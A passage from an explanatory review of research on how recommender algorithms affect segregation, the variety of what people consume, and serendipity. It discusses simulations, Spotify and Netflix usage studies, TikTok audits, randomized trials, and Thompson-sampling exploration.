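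Weng and colleagues compared four algorithms. The table shows their results for Boston, with random choice among the reachable places as a reference. The accuracy score is higher when the place a person actually visited is nearer the top of the list. "Unvisited" means that no simulated resident went there in the previous three months.

| Algorithm | Ranks places by | Offline accuracy | Segregation | Places unvisited |
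|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | The resident's own past visits | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% |
| ItemKNN | Similarity to places the resident visits | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% |
| UserKNN | Visits by similar people | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% |
| Markov | Where people generally go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% |
| Random choice | Nothing | none | 0.163 | 3% |
| Real visits | No recommender | none | 0.291 | none |

In all four areas, the more accurate algorithms produced more segregation. UR-POI raised segregation 15 to 21 per cent above the real level. In Boston, it raised segregation for the poorest group, already the most segregated, from 0.360 to 0.413. ItemKNN stayed close to the real level, and the two least accurate algorithms fell below it.

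The link with accuracy mostly reflects habit. People often return to the same places, so an algorithm that lists the places a resident usually visits will predict well. UR-POI ranks only places the resident has already visited, so a company whose app is meant for discovery would be unlikely to rely on it alone. Few companies would choose Markov either, because it predicts badly. The more realistic choice is between ItemKNN, which hardly changes segregation, and UserKNN, which lowers it by roughly 13 to 23 per cent compared with real visits.

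UserKNN achieves this by sending people to the same places, and it left the most places unvisited in every area. Across all areas and algorithms, 21 to 71 per cent of places were unvisited at the end, compared with 5 to 30 per cent when Weng and colleagues trained the algorithms only once. Retraining accounts for more than half of the unvisited places in every case. If a noodle shop has two regulars and the app sends both elsewhere for four months, the shop drops out of the training data. The app then never suggests it again, and nobody can rediscover it by walking past, because every food trip in the main simulation follows a suggestion.

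A venue counted as "unvisited" may still have plenty of customers, because the simulated residents are a small sample of each area's population. The losses were larger in less busy neighbourhoods and somewhat larger in poorer ones. This probably matters for serendipity as well as for the venues' owners, since people from elsewhere are less likely to know those neighbourhoods.

### Moving quieter places up the list

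Weng and colleagues tested a remedy called tail-boost, which re-ranks an existing algorithm's list in favour of less popular places:

new score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × quietness

quietness = 1 ÷ log(2 + number of residents who visited in the past four months)

They rescale both the original score and quietness from 0 to 1 before combining them, and λ sets the strength of the boost. Suppose a busy pizzeria has an original score of 1 and a quietness of 0, while a little-known café has an original score of 0.5 and a quietness of 1. The pizzeria leads by 0.8 to 0.6 when λ is 0.2, but the café leads by 0.675 to 0.65 when λ is 0.35.

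For each algorithm in Boston, they chose the largest λ they had tested that cost no more than 15 per cent of offline accuracy. These results come from one simulation each:

| Algorithm | λ | Accuracy lost | Change in places unvisited | Change in segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 0.55 | 11.3% | −58% | −7.0% |
| ItemKNN | 0.35 | 13.7% | −54% | −14.2% |
| UserKNN | 0.45 | 13.5% | −75% | −3.6% |
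| Markov | 0.35 | 14.5% | −73% | +1.1% |

Tail-boost clearly keeps more places in circulation, but its effect on segregation is modest. Even with it, UR-POI still left people 13 per cent more segregated than in reality. Tail-boost also doesn't always lead to discoveries. When applied to UR-POI, it can choose only among places the resident already knows, so it might bring back a forgotten favourite but can't suggest somewhere new.

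Another remedy matched each person's list to the share of less popular places in their past visits. It had a much smaller effect, reducing the number of unvisited places by about 9 per cent at best. Most people have visited few less popular places, so a list that copies those proportions will also contain few. Spreading recommendations across a viewer's known interests has the same limitation.

A company that chose its system by offline accuracy would reject tail-boost, because tail-boost moves places that people visited down the list. Its benefits appear only after people follow the new suggestions and the system learns from those visits. The company would also keep UR-POI rather than switch to ItemKNN, although switching reduces accuracy by only 4 to 5 per cent and lowers both segregation and the number of unvisited places in all four areas.

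### What the simulated residents cannot do

The main results assume that residents follow the app on every food trip, which is unrealistic. Weng and colleagues also tested adoption rates from 25 to 75 per cent in Boston. The algorithms ranked in the same order on segregation, but fewer places went unvisited because people still made some visits of their own. The main figures are therefore best read as an upper range. Adoption also matters in simulations of navigation apps. Simulations commonly find that individual diversity rises and aggregate diversity falls, but a randomized experiment on Spotify found the reverse, and assumptions about users may explain the difference.

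The simulated residents also keep fixed schedules and don't judge their meals, so a good or bad dinner can't change how often they eat out, what they tell friends or whether they trust the app. The algorithms are mostly old, too. Weng and colleagues tested one neural system, LightGCN, in Boston, where it produced about as much segregation as UserKNN but left only 18 per cent of places unvisited. They did not test AI assistants, which can draw on reviews and users' requests and may behave quite differently.

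The simulation cannot measure serendipity because it doesn't model whether people like or dislike anything. Some chance encounters do depend on different income groups visiting the same places. But people can share a restaurant without talking, and the formula would count a lunchtime customer and a late-night customer as mixing even if they were never there together. Random choice produced the least segregation, but it would also send people to many restaurants where they didn't want to eat.

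## What usage records show about deployed recommenders

Records from real services show what people actually did with a recommender in place, and they can cover millions of people for years. But they don't show what the same people would have done without it. Researchers often compare heavy users of recommendations with light users, and the two groups may have differed from the start. This problem, known as selection, can produce a strong pattern even if the recommender has no effect.

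### Films on MovieLens

Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the filter bubble*, studied whether the range of films MovieLens users watched narrowed over time, using their ratings as a record of what they watched. As Nguyen (2014) explains in a blog post, the researchers dropped each user's first 15 ratings, which MovieLens collects to learn a new user's tastes. They also dropped ratings from the next three months, when people may still be rating films they saw years ago. They then divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and measured how similar the films were, using tags that describe their content.

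"Exploring the Filter Bubble" divided each user's history into blocks of consecutive ratings, then compared users who had taken recommendations in at least half of their blocks with users who had taken none. The recommended films became slightly more alike over time, and so did the films people rated. But the range of films narrowed less for users who followed recommendations than for those who ignored them, and the followers gave films higher ratings.

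This finding is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the filter bubble, in which following recommendations narrows what people consume. Aridor and colleagues designed their model of cautious viewers, who explore more with recommendations than without them, partly to explain the finding.

Selection could explain the result just as well. Someone who regularly asks a film site for ideas probably wants to try new things, and might have got ideas from critics or friends without MovieLens. Someone who ignores the suggestions may be using the site to log films they watch from a single genre, such as 1970s horror. The narrowing may also partly reflect the order in which people rate films. A user who rates the famous films of every genre first and minor westerns later will seem to narrow, and dropping three months of ratings may not fully remove this effect.

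### Listening on Spotify

A much larger study, *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), found the opposite association. Anderson, Maystre and their colleagues all had Spotify affiliations. They used data on more than 100 million users, who played songs about 70 billion times in four weeks of July 2019.

To measure variety, the researchers first needed to know how alike any two songs are. They used a model trained on more than 850 million playlists to guess a song from the songs around it. The model represents each song by 40 numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. Songs that tend to appear in the same company have arrows pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows then measures similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A listener's score compares the songs they played with the average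 of those songs:

similarity score = average, over all plays, of cosine(song, listener's average song)

A high score means narrow listening. If one person divides their time equally between two Beatles songs whose arrows are equally long and 20 degrees apart, the average lies 10 degrees from each, and the score is 0.98. Another person who divides their time equally between a funk song and a Gregorian chant, 120 degrees apart, scores 0.5. A Gini coefficient based only on play counts would be the same for both listeners.

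Anderson and colleagues separately scored how varied two kinds of listening were. "Organic" listening came from searches, people's own collections and playlists made by other users. "Programmed" listening came from personalized playlists, curated playlists and automatic radio stations. For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was less varied than organic listening.

Users who listened to more varied music were also more valuable to the company. The table compares users with the most and least varied listening who played similar numbers of songs. Figures are percentage points above or below the average for all users in that analysis.

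| Outcome a year later | Narrow listeners | Varied listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Least active subscribers who left | 30 above | 5 above |
| Highly active subscribers who left | 3 above | 7 below |
| Most active free users who subscribed | 3 above | 38 above |

Finally, subscribers whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 played more from their own playlists and less from programmed sources. Anderson and colleagues say clearly that these results are associations. Together they suggest that recommendations keep people's listening narrow and so make them more likely to leave, but each result also has a plausible explanation in which recommendations do no harm.

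Comparing the same person's organic and programmed listening doesn't control for the occasion. Someone may put on a jazz playlist for dinner because they want an hour of similar music, and search for whatever comes to mind the rest of the week. The classification may also understate the influence of recommendations. If a personalized playlist introduces a listener to a Malian guitarist and they save the album, later plays from their collection count as organic.

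The number of plays matters too, because a small sample tends to look narrow. A person who plays only one programmed song gets a score of 1 for programmed listening. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, found a similar problem in six months of logs from a news app. People seemed to read a narrower range of news than the app recommended, but the gap shrank when Park cut each person's recommendations to the number of articles they had clicked, though some difference in concentration remained. Only 11 per cent of the clicks Park could check were on articles in that day's recommendations, compared with 9 per cent expected from the pool of candidates. Most of the reading therefore came through other parts of the app, such as headlines and category tabs, so the recommendation list explains little of its narrowness.

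Anderson and colleagues point out that a love of music may lead people both to listen widely and to keep their subscriptions. Listening variety also seems fairly stable, since users' variety scores in the same month of consecutive years had a correlation of 0.56. Persuading a narrow listener to play more genres might therefore do nothing to keep them subscribed.

The people whose listening broadened may have changed for reasons outside Spotify. Someone who joins a choir or starts dating a jazz fan will probably make new playlists, which leaves less time for the app's suggestions. In that case, the new interest causes both the broader listening and less use of recommendations. Turning away from recommendations may still have broadened people's listening, but we can't determine from these records how often that happened.

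Anderson and colleagues also ran a one-week randomized experiment with 540,000 free users, on playlists of hits from particular decades. Narrow listeners played 26 per cent more songs, and varied listeners 10 per cent more, when songs were ranked by similarity to the user's taste rather than by popularity. This helps explain why a company that runs short tests would favour similarity. The experiment did not test whether similarity made anyone's listening narrower, but a separate randomized trial of podcast recommendations addresses that question.

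### Netflix with a different recommender

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) tried to deal with selection directly by estimating what people would watch if Netflix used a simpler recommender. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and have a financial stake in it. The sixth, Guy Aridor, was a paid contractor and no longer has a stake.

They used 35 days of viewing by about two million American users in early 2025, when the catalogue had about 7,000 titles. Their model treats each day as a choice between watching one title and watching nothing. A title's appeal to a viewer has three parts:

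appeal = fit with the viewer's taste + boost from being recommended + chance

The model estimates taste from the viewer's history, and the boost from a recommendation depends on the title and its place on the homepage. The researchers can separate the two because viewers with similar histories sometimes see different recommendations, in part because Netflix deliberately tries out alternatives. Suppose 6 in 1,000 viewers watch a film when it appears in the top rows, but only 2 in 1,000 similar viewers watch it when it does not. Taste then accounts for two of the six viewings and the recommendation for the other four.

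This works only if the two groups are similar. If Netflix promoted the film to people who had just watched its trailer, and the model did not include that information, the estimate of the recommendation's effect would include interest that already existed.

Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model against a five-week randomized experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix showed more titles of one kind, such as unscripted shows, in place of a random selection of others. The researchers then measured where the lost viewing went. For example, if people watched the replaced titles 100 fewer times, watched one promoted series 30 more times and watched nothing 20 more times, 30 per cent of the lost viewing went to that series and 20 per cent left Netflix. They fitted the model to a control group and used it to predict these percentages. The predicted and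 measured percentages had a correlation of 0.86.

That is good evidence that the model can predict the effects of moderate changes to the homepage. The main results rely on more extrapolation, because they concern replacing all the recommendations at once. In the table, engagement is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of every title's share of viewing, so it is 0.1 if ten titles have equal shares and 0.28 if one takes half and the other nine split the rest equally. All figures are changes from the current system.

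| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

Matrix factorization is the older method, which matches short lists of numbers for users and titles, and Netflix relied on such methods about a decade ago. Zielnicki and colleagues used a basic, untuned version, so a carefully tuned one would probably lose less than 4 per cent. But they argue that their estimates probably understate the losses, because people would trust the homepage less if it kept showing them poor suggestions.

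The loss of variety is less clear than the concentration figures suggest. A 42.5 per cent rise in concentration is equivalent to a fall of about 30 per cent in the number of equally watched titles. But the concentration measure squares each title's share of viewing, which gives most of the weight to the biggest hits. The Gini coefficient hardly changes, so there is little sign that viewing would become more unequal across the catalogue.

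Both measures also describe diversity across all viewers combined, not the variety of any one person's viewing. Zielnicki and colleagues cite the Spotify study as evidence that variety matters for long-term satisfaction, but the association in that study was with the diversity of individual users' listening.

Viewers who get a Netflix recommendation for a title are much more likely to watch it than an average viewer who doesn't. According to the study's model, 51 per cent of that difference exists because they were already more interested in the title. A researcher who ignored this selection would therefore estimate the recommendation's effect at roughly twice its actual size.

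Of the rest, 7 per cent is the effect a recommendation would have on an average viewer, and 42 per cent is the additional effect of choosing viewers who respond more strongly. The second figure depends heavily on the model's design, in which recommending a title multiplies the odds of watching it by the same factor for every viewer. Tripling the odds raises a 0.1 per cent chance to 0.3 per cent, but a 2 per cent chance to nearly 6 per cent. The design therefore builds in the assumption that interested viewers respond more, and the randomized check did not test this assumption separately.

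Targeting helped moderately popular titles most. This is promising for serendipity, because these titles appeal strongly to a fairly large minority of viewers who might not find them otherwise. Very obscure titles benefited less, so the system may be better at introducing viewers to a well-liked Korean thriller than to a little-known amateur film.

### Compared with what?

Netflix's recommender appears to lead to more varied viewing than a list of hits would. Compared with recommending random titles, it greatly increases viewing with very little loss of variety. Random recommendations probably add so little variety because people ignore most of them and look for something they already know. The study did not compare the system with a human editor's selection or with a homepage that only offers search, and either comparison could give a different result.

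The same problem affects the other usage records. Spotify users' programmed listening is narrower than what they choose for themselves, but they can choose from tens of millions of songs. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Datta and others which found that people listened to more music, and more varied music, after they started streaming. A subscriber's listening could therefore be narrower than it would be without Spotify's recommendations but still much broader than when they owned forty CDs.

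### How much TikTok explores

TikTok offers less room for a viewer's own choices, since its main feed plays one recommended video after another. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used viewing histories donated by 347 people and analysed the first 1,000 videos seen by each of the 220 people who had watched that many. They labelled a video as based on known interests if it had certain links to the person's earlier activity, such as sharing a hashtag with a recent video the person had liked or watched to the end.

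A little over half of the videos qualified. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20 per cent still qualified by coincidence. They concluded that TikTok used people's known interests in 30 to 50 per cent of its recommendations.

Vombatkere and colleagues class the remaining videos as exploration because they found no link between them and the user's past behaviour. But TikTok might show someone a foraging video because people with similar histories loved it, even if it shares no hashtag with anything that person has watched. Other videos may be hits that TikTok shows to nearly everyone. The true rate of exploration could therefore be much lower than 50 to 70 per cent.

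For a newer audit, *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues ran 42 bots in the summer of 2024. Most of the bots watched about 3,000 videos over a week. Each bot liked and rewatched videos about gaming, food or both, followed their creators, and skipped almost everything else. TikTok usually began to show more matching videos within the first 200. Overall, 67 per cent of the videos shown to the gaming bots were about gaming, and 52 per cent of those shown to the food bots were about food. Bots that received more matching videos also encountered fewer new hashtags.

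Even the gaming bots' feeds were about one-third non-gaming videos, which Baumann and colleagues take as a sign of substantial exploration. That share seems to overstate discovery, because videos outside the bots' interests tended to be more popular, so many may have been mainstream hits. The bots also signaled their interests unusually strongly. Few people like and rewatch every cooking video they see, so a real person's feed might well be less concentrated.

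Audits of TikTok also go out of date quickly. In January and February 2025, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues repeated parts of earlier audits for *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025). Two bots that behaved identically received videos whose hashtags had an average similarity of 10 per cent, compared with 35 per cent in an audit about three years earlier. TikTok may have been exploring more, or its users may have been uploading more varied videos. Mosnar and colleagues also found that changing the measure of similarity could reverse a conclusion. Another reason for caution is that bot audits have mostly used TikTok's website, although about two-thirds of its traffic comes from mobile devices, according to Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*.

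### Variety and welcome surprises

None of these records shows whether an encounter was serendipitous. MovieLens comes closest, since the range of films narrowed less for people who followed its recommendations, and they gave higher ratings. But a high rating does not show that the film surprised them, and people who take a site's advice may be easier to please.

Variety can also rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with discovery. If a toddler demands nursery rhymes in the car every morning, the parent's Spotify account will look more varied, although the parent may find the songs neither refreshing nor enriching. Conversely, if the man who discovered the Belarusian new wave band then played more new wave and less of everything else, his listening would look narrower, even though the recommendation was one of the best he ever received.

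## Randomized experiments on personalization and variety

A randomized experiment avoids the selection problem in usage records because it assigns the personalized version at random. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the largest such experiments on variety, a test of podcast recommendations on Spotify. Personalization raised the number of podcasts people streamed by 28.90 per cent, made the average listener's podcasts 11.51 per cent less varied, and raised aggregate diversity by 5.96 per cent.

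### Podcasts on Spotify

The trial ran for two weeks in April and May 2019 and covered about 850,000 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw a shelf of ten suggestions near the top of the home screen. The control group's shelf held the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. For the treatment group, a neural network chose ten podcasts based on each person's music listening and demographics. The suggestions stayed the same throughout, and the shelf disappeared once a user had streamed or followed any podcast.

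Holtz and colleagues sorted each person's streams into 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, and measured individual diversity with a formula called Shannon entropy:

individual diversity = −(sum over categories of share × ln(share))

It is 0 for someone who streams a single category and 0.69 for someone who divides their streams equally between two. The aggregate measure compares each listener's mix of categories with the average mix, using the same cosine as the study of music listening on Spotify:

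aggregate diversity = average over listeners of (1 − cosine(listener's mix, average mix))²

Personalization can reduce individual diversity while increasing aggregate diversity. Suppose Ana and Ben see the popular list, and each streams comedy half the time and true crime the other half. Each scores 0.69 for individual diversity, and their aggregate diversity is 0 because their mixes are identical. With personalized lists, Ana streams only comedy and Ben only true crime. Their individual scores fall to 0, and the aggregate score rises to about 0.09.

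But in both cases, their combined listening is half comedy and half true crime. The trial's aggregate measure therefore shows how much listeners differ from one another, whereas aggregate diversity usually means how widely their combined listening is spread.

The 11.51 per cent fall in individual diversity was measured only among people who streamed at least one podcast, and personalization increased their number by 36 per cent. The extra listeners streamed about 1.5 podcasts each on average, which leaves little room for variety. Holtz and colleagues therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with either list. They found a fall of 11.29 per cent, so the extra listeners do not explain the result.

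The category labels might explain some of the fall. A podcast's creator can give it several labels, and Holtz and colleagues divided each stream equally among the podcast's labels. One episode of a podcast with four labels scores 1.39, twice the score of two episodes from different single-label podcasts. The researchers could not tell how much of the fall came from people choosing podcasts with fewer labels.

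Across everyone in the trial, with people who streamed nothing counted as 0, personalization raised average individual diversity by 21.16 per cent. This figure is arguably more relevant to serendipity, since someone who never tries a podcast can't discover one they love. Also, a friend might well have mentioned a podcast from the popular list anyway.

The effects shrank quickly after the trial ended, and some disappeared within two and a half months. Two weeks of personalized suggestions evidently did not narrow people's tastes permanently. They also didn't create much of a lasting podcast habit, which is weak evidence against the idea that the extra listening consisted of finds people valued. A few people may still have found a favourite without it showing in the average. Spotify's home screen also showed podcasts much more often in some of those months than in others, so the decline is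 hard to interpret precisely.

Holtz and colleagues suggest that the recommendations also affected what people looked for on their own. Streams from other parts of the app rose by about 10 per cent, and among people who streamed from those parts, variety was about 3 per cent lower. A simpler explanation for at least some of this is that the shelf vanished after the first stream, so a person who wanted the next episode had to find it elsewhere, for example through search or their library.

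### An editor against an algorithm

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, compared personalization with the judgement of human editors at a large German news site between December 2017 and May 2018. Each time a reader opened the homepage, the site randomly showed them either the editors' order or a version in which an algorithm picked the fourth article. The algorithm chose an article from the category the reader seemed most likely to click on. It could pick only from the roughly 80 articles that editors had already put on the page, so the experiment tested a small amount of personalization within a human selection.

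The researchers measured how concentrated each reader's clicks were across broad categories such as politics, sport and finance. As in the Netflix study, they squared each category's percentage share and added the results, so a reader whose clicks all went to one category would score 10,000. The average score was about 7,500, and for the fourth slot it was 6 per cent higher with the algorithm. That is roughly the difference between a reader who splits their clicks 85 to 15 between politics and sport and one who splits them 88 to 12.

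The effect on everything a person read was probably much smaller, since the fourth slot received only about 3 per cent of the site's clicks. Many readers would have clicked on it only once or twice during the trial, and a reader with one click always counts as fully concentrated. This raises the average concentration in both versions, but it doesn't explain why it was higher with the algorithm.

Reading narrowed more among people who visited more often. Claussen and colleagues call this causal evidence that algorithms lead people down a "rabbit hole" by reinforcing their preferences. That is plausible, because the algorithm needed data before it could personalize well. It attracted fewer clicks than the editors among readers with up to three earlier visits, but 18.5 per cent more among those with about 50. However, the experiment did not randomize how often people visited. Frequent visitors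 may have had stronger preferences from the start, in which case the algorithm would have narrowed their reading more even if nobody's preferences had changed.

The editors did better on days with surprising political developments or sudden interest in sport, such as when German athletes won gold medals at the 2018 Winter Olympics. Someone who never clicks on sport may still want to read about a gold medal, but an algorithm based on their past clicks is unlikely to suggest it. Human selection may therefore be especially useful for finds that depend on recent events rather than a person's usual interests.

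### Shops with and without recommendations

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports a trial that ran for two weeks in August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large retailer and included more than 1.1 million visitors. The control group saw no recommendations. Two treatment groups saw a panel on each product page. One panel suggested items that people who viewed the product had also viewed, and the other suggested items that buyers had also bought.

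Both panels made total sales more concentrated, as measured by the Gini coefficient across product subcategories, and the panel based on purchases had the larger effect. This increase in concentration matches simulations that Fleder and Hosanagar published four years before the trial. Neither panel clearly changed the variety of what individuals bought. Lee and Hosanagar found that recommendations helped people explore, but that similar people explored the same kinds of products.

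The finding about individuals is weak evidence that the variety of what each person bought stayed the same. Fewer than 2 per cent of visitors bought anything, and most buyers bought one item. The researchers also calculated each person's Gini coefficient across all the site's subcategories, including hundreds where that person bought nothing. The scores were therefore all close to 0.998, and even a shopper who tried several new kinds of product would hardly have changed the average.

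Sales became more concentrated even though niche products sold more, because sales of popular products rose by more. If a niche lamp goes from 10 sales to 11 while a popular one goes from 100 to 130, the niche lamp's share falls from about 9 to 8 per cent. Aggregate diversity measured by market share would therefore fall, even though one more person has discovered the niche lamp.

*How Do Recommendations Help Consumers Search for Products?* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2023) reports a field experiment at an online retailer in which shoppers with access to recommendations used the site's other search tools less. Some of what recommendations appear to add may therefore replace what shoppers would have found by searching or browsing.

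*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) describes a trial at a large online retailer that compared personalized rankings with a single list of bestsellers. Personalization led people to search and buy more. Using a model of how people search, the researchers estimated that it also made consumers substantially better off, even though the ranking gave some weight to the retailer's profits. These results suggest that people found more products they wanted, but not necessarily more surprising or varied ones.

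Korganbekova and Zuber (*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, 2024) looked more closely at which products people bought. Their trial at Wayfair, a furniture retailer where Zuber worked, covered 9 million customers and ran from January 2020 to December 2021. Control customers saw bestsellers first, while treatment customers saw products chosen to match what they had clicked on, put in their basket or bought before in the same category.

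Personalization changed the rankings a great deal. Among dining chairs, the 50 bestselling products had a median position of 74, on the second page, while smaller sellers' products typically moved up about four pages. Purchases changed much less. Customers in the personalized group bought products with about 5 per cent fewer past sales, although sellers with below-median revenue earned 20 per cent more.

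Products that looked moderately unusual gained the most from personalization. Korganbekova and Zuber suggest that people who want something very unusual can already find it by typing specific keywords. Their extra gain was small, but the pattern resembles the Netflix finding that targeting helped moderately popular titles most.

Customers who saw personalized rankings were also 2.3 per cent more likely to buy again in the same category. The study reports 10 per cent fewer returns, but only for products that the algorithm had picked for the customer. Although the rankings were randomly assigned, customers chose whether to buy those products. People who bought a chair resembling ones they had already clicked on may have been surer of what they wanted, and so less likely to return it.

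These are good signs that the products suited people, but they provide little evidence about serendipity. A customer who clicks on blue chairs will see more blue chairs next time. The chair they buy may be much less popular than the site's bestseller but still exactly the kind they were looking for. Personalization can therefore spread sales across more products while showing each person a narrower selection.

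### The political filter bubble

Some of the largest experiments have tested the political version of the filter bubble claim. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant effect on political polarization or knowledge.

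Liu, Hu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (2025). They built a site resembling YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 participants either balanced or politically slanted recommendations of real videos. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy views.

These trials make it less likely that a few weeks or months of personalization greatly change political opinions. But personalization can still change the range of things people encounter. In the Facebook trial, the chronological feed showed people more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, although their attitudes did not change. Neither trial tested whether anyone found a new hobby, author or band. A chronological feed may also be a poor baseline for measuring discovery,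 since most of its posts come from people and pages the user already follows.

In the German news trial, personalization also increased the share of clicks on political stories more among readers in states where extreme parties had won more votes. This shows that those readers saw or chose more political stories, but it doesn't establish that the stories were more one-sided. A state's election results are a poor guide to any one reader's views.

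### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between the trials comes from what each compared with personalization and what it measured.

| Trial | Compared with | Measure | Change with recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Popular podcasts | Variety of each listener's categories | 11.5% lower |
| Spotify | Popular podcasts | Difference between listeners | 6% higher |
| German news site | Editors' choice | Concentration of each reader's clicks | 6% higher |
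| Canadian retailer | No recommendations | Variety of each person's purchases | No clear change |
| Canadian retailer | No recommendations | Concentration of all sales | Higher |
| Wayfair | Bestsellers | Past sales of products bought | 5% lower |

A list of hits pushes everyone towards the same few items, so replacing it with personalized suggestions should make people's choices less alike. Adding recommendations where the page previously had none can make choices more alike, because collaborative filtering has the most data about popular products and tends to suggest them. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation followed the same pattern.

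The effect of personalization on the variety of one person's choices also depends on what it replaces. An editor's front page and a list of popular items both serve many kinds of people, so they are likely to include categories that a particular person would not choose. A personalized list can leave those out. This would explain why personalization narrowed individual choices in the Spotify and news trials but had no clear effect at the Canadian retailer, where the control group had no shared list to broaden its purchases.

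The baseline cannot explain everything, however, because one type of recommender had different effects in two experiments with the same baseline. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes these experiments, by Matt and others, with customers of an online music store. In the first, collaborative filtering, bestseller lists and random suggestions all increased sales diversity compared with no recommendations, while content-based filtering, which matches the features of items to a person's past choices, did not. In the second, collaborative filtering reduced diversity across the store, random suggestions increased it, and the other methods made no difference.

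The age and length of the trials also limit what they show about current systems. The Spotify and Canadian trials each lasted two weeks. Spotify did not update its suggestions during its trial, so it tested personalization without the repeated retraining that caused much of the narrowing in simulations. Wayfair's trial was long enough for such effects to appear, but it measured purchases rather than whether people developed new interests.

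Unlike the Taobao experiment, none of these trials included a survey on whether what people found was a welcome surprise. Spotify could have run one cheaply, since a few thousand listeners in each group would probably have been enough.

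## Live tests of recommenders built to explore

Several large platforms have built recommenders that explore, partly to interrupt the feedback loop, and have tested them on live users. In most tests, people watched or bought a slightly wider range of things, with little or no loss of engagement. None of the platforms reported asking users whether what they found was a welcome surprise.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes user exploration, which introduces people to unfamiliar subjects, from item exploration, which gives new or little-watched videos a chance to reach an audience. User exploration is closer to serendipity. The study is mainly about item exploration, which also matters because nobody can stumble on a video that the system never shows.

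### Scoring by a random draw

The simplest way to explore is to reserve some slots for unfamiliar items. Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, is more selective. The system draws a random score for each item from its range of plausible scores, then ranks the items by their draws. An item with a very uncertain score will sometimes get a high draw and appear near the top. Researchers call the choice between proven and uncertain options a bandit problem, after a gambler who must decide between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better.

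Su and colleagues built Thompson sampling into Google's short-video recommender with a method called a neural linear bandit. It works as follows:

1. A neural network turns the features of the user and the video into a list of 128 numbers, φ.
2. A weighted sum of those numbers gives a predicted score for how likely the user is to finish the video.
3. The system calculates how uncertain the prediction is from how often it has seen similar lists in its training data.
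4. It draws a score from a normal distribution with that mean and that uncertainty.
5. It ranks the candidates by their draws, shows the top ones and adds the user's responses to the training data.

In symbols:

mean = φᵀβ

variance = σ² × φᵀΣ⁻¹φ

Here β is the list of weights, Σ is a matrix that summarizes all the past lists, and σ² sets the overall amount of exploration. In the simplest case, where each type of user and video has its own feature, the variance is about σ² divided by the number of past examples of that type. Su and colleagues set σ² to 10, so 1,000 examples would give a standard deviation of 0.1 and ten examples would give 1.

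Suppose the system has to choose between a cooking video and a foraging video for someone who watches a lot of cooking:

| | Cooking | Foraging |
|---|---|---|
| Similar past examples | 1,000 | 10 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Predicted chance of finishing | 60% | 40% |
| Draw on one visit | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Chance implied by the draw | 61% | 67% |

An ordinary recommender would put cooking first every time. Thompson sampling puts foraging first on this visit, and on about 21 per cent of visits overall. If the mean is still −0.4 after 1,000 examples, foraging will almost never come first again. If the mean has risen to 0.8, which corresponds to a 69 per cent chance of finishing, foraging will nearly always come first.

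Random prediction errors also helped the listeners in Knight's model, but Thompson sampling adds the most randomness where its predictions are least certain. *Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026), which applies the method to advertisements, points out that an item with a long record of poor results will therefore rarely appear. Engineers can also control the rate of exploration directly. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a way to choose the probability that a new item beats the established winner, the 21 per cent in this example.

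Simpler methods can work nearly as well as bandits. Pinterest has used a bonus that shrinks as more people see an item. In *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a neural linear bandit raised engagement with fresh content by 5.83 per cent more than this bonus did, but the company kept the bonus in some places because it was easier to run and interpret. *Breaking the Loop* (2026), a study of YouTube Music, notes that simpler predictions can match bandits when new items arrive too quickly for the bandits to learn much.

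A recommender's predictions about a video can be uncertain even when the video wouldn't surprise the user. In Google's system, uncertainty was higher for newer and less popular videos, with correlations of −0.35 with a video's age and −0.26 with its popularity. The method might therefore show a cooking fan a new cooking video more readily than an old, popular video about foraging.

### Why ordinary A/B tests miss the benefit

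Su and colleagues report that ordinary A/B tests of exploration often find neutral or even negative effects on engagement. One reason is that the harm to engagement comes before the benefits. Another is that both groups share the same videos. Suppose 5 per cent of users get an exploratory recommender. They sit through some dull videos, and a few of them discover a foraging channel they love. The system learns from their reactions and starts to recommend the channel to everyone, including the control group. Both groups enjoy the channel but only one sat through the dull videos, so the test shows lower engagement for the exploratory group.

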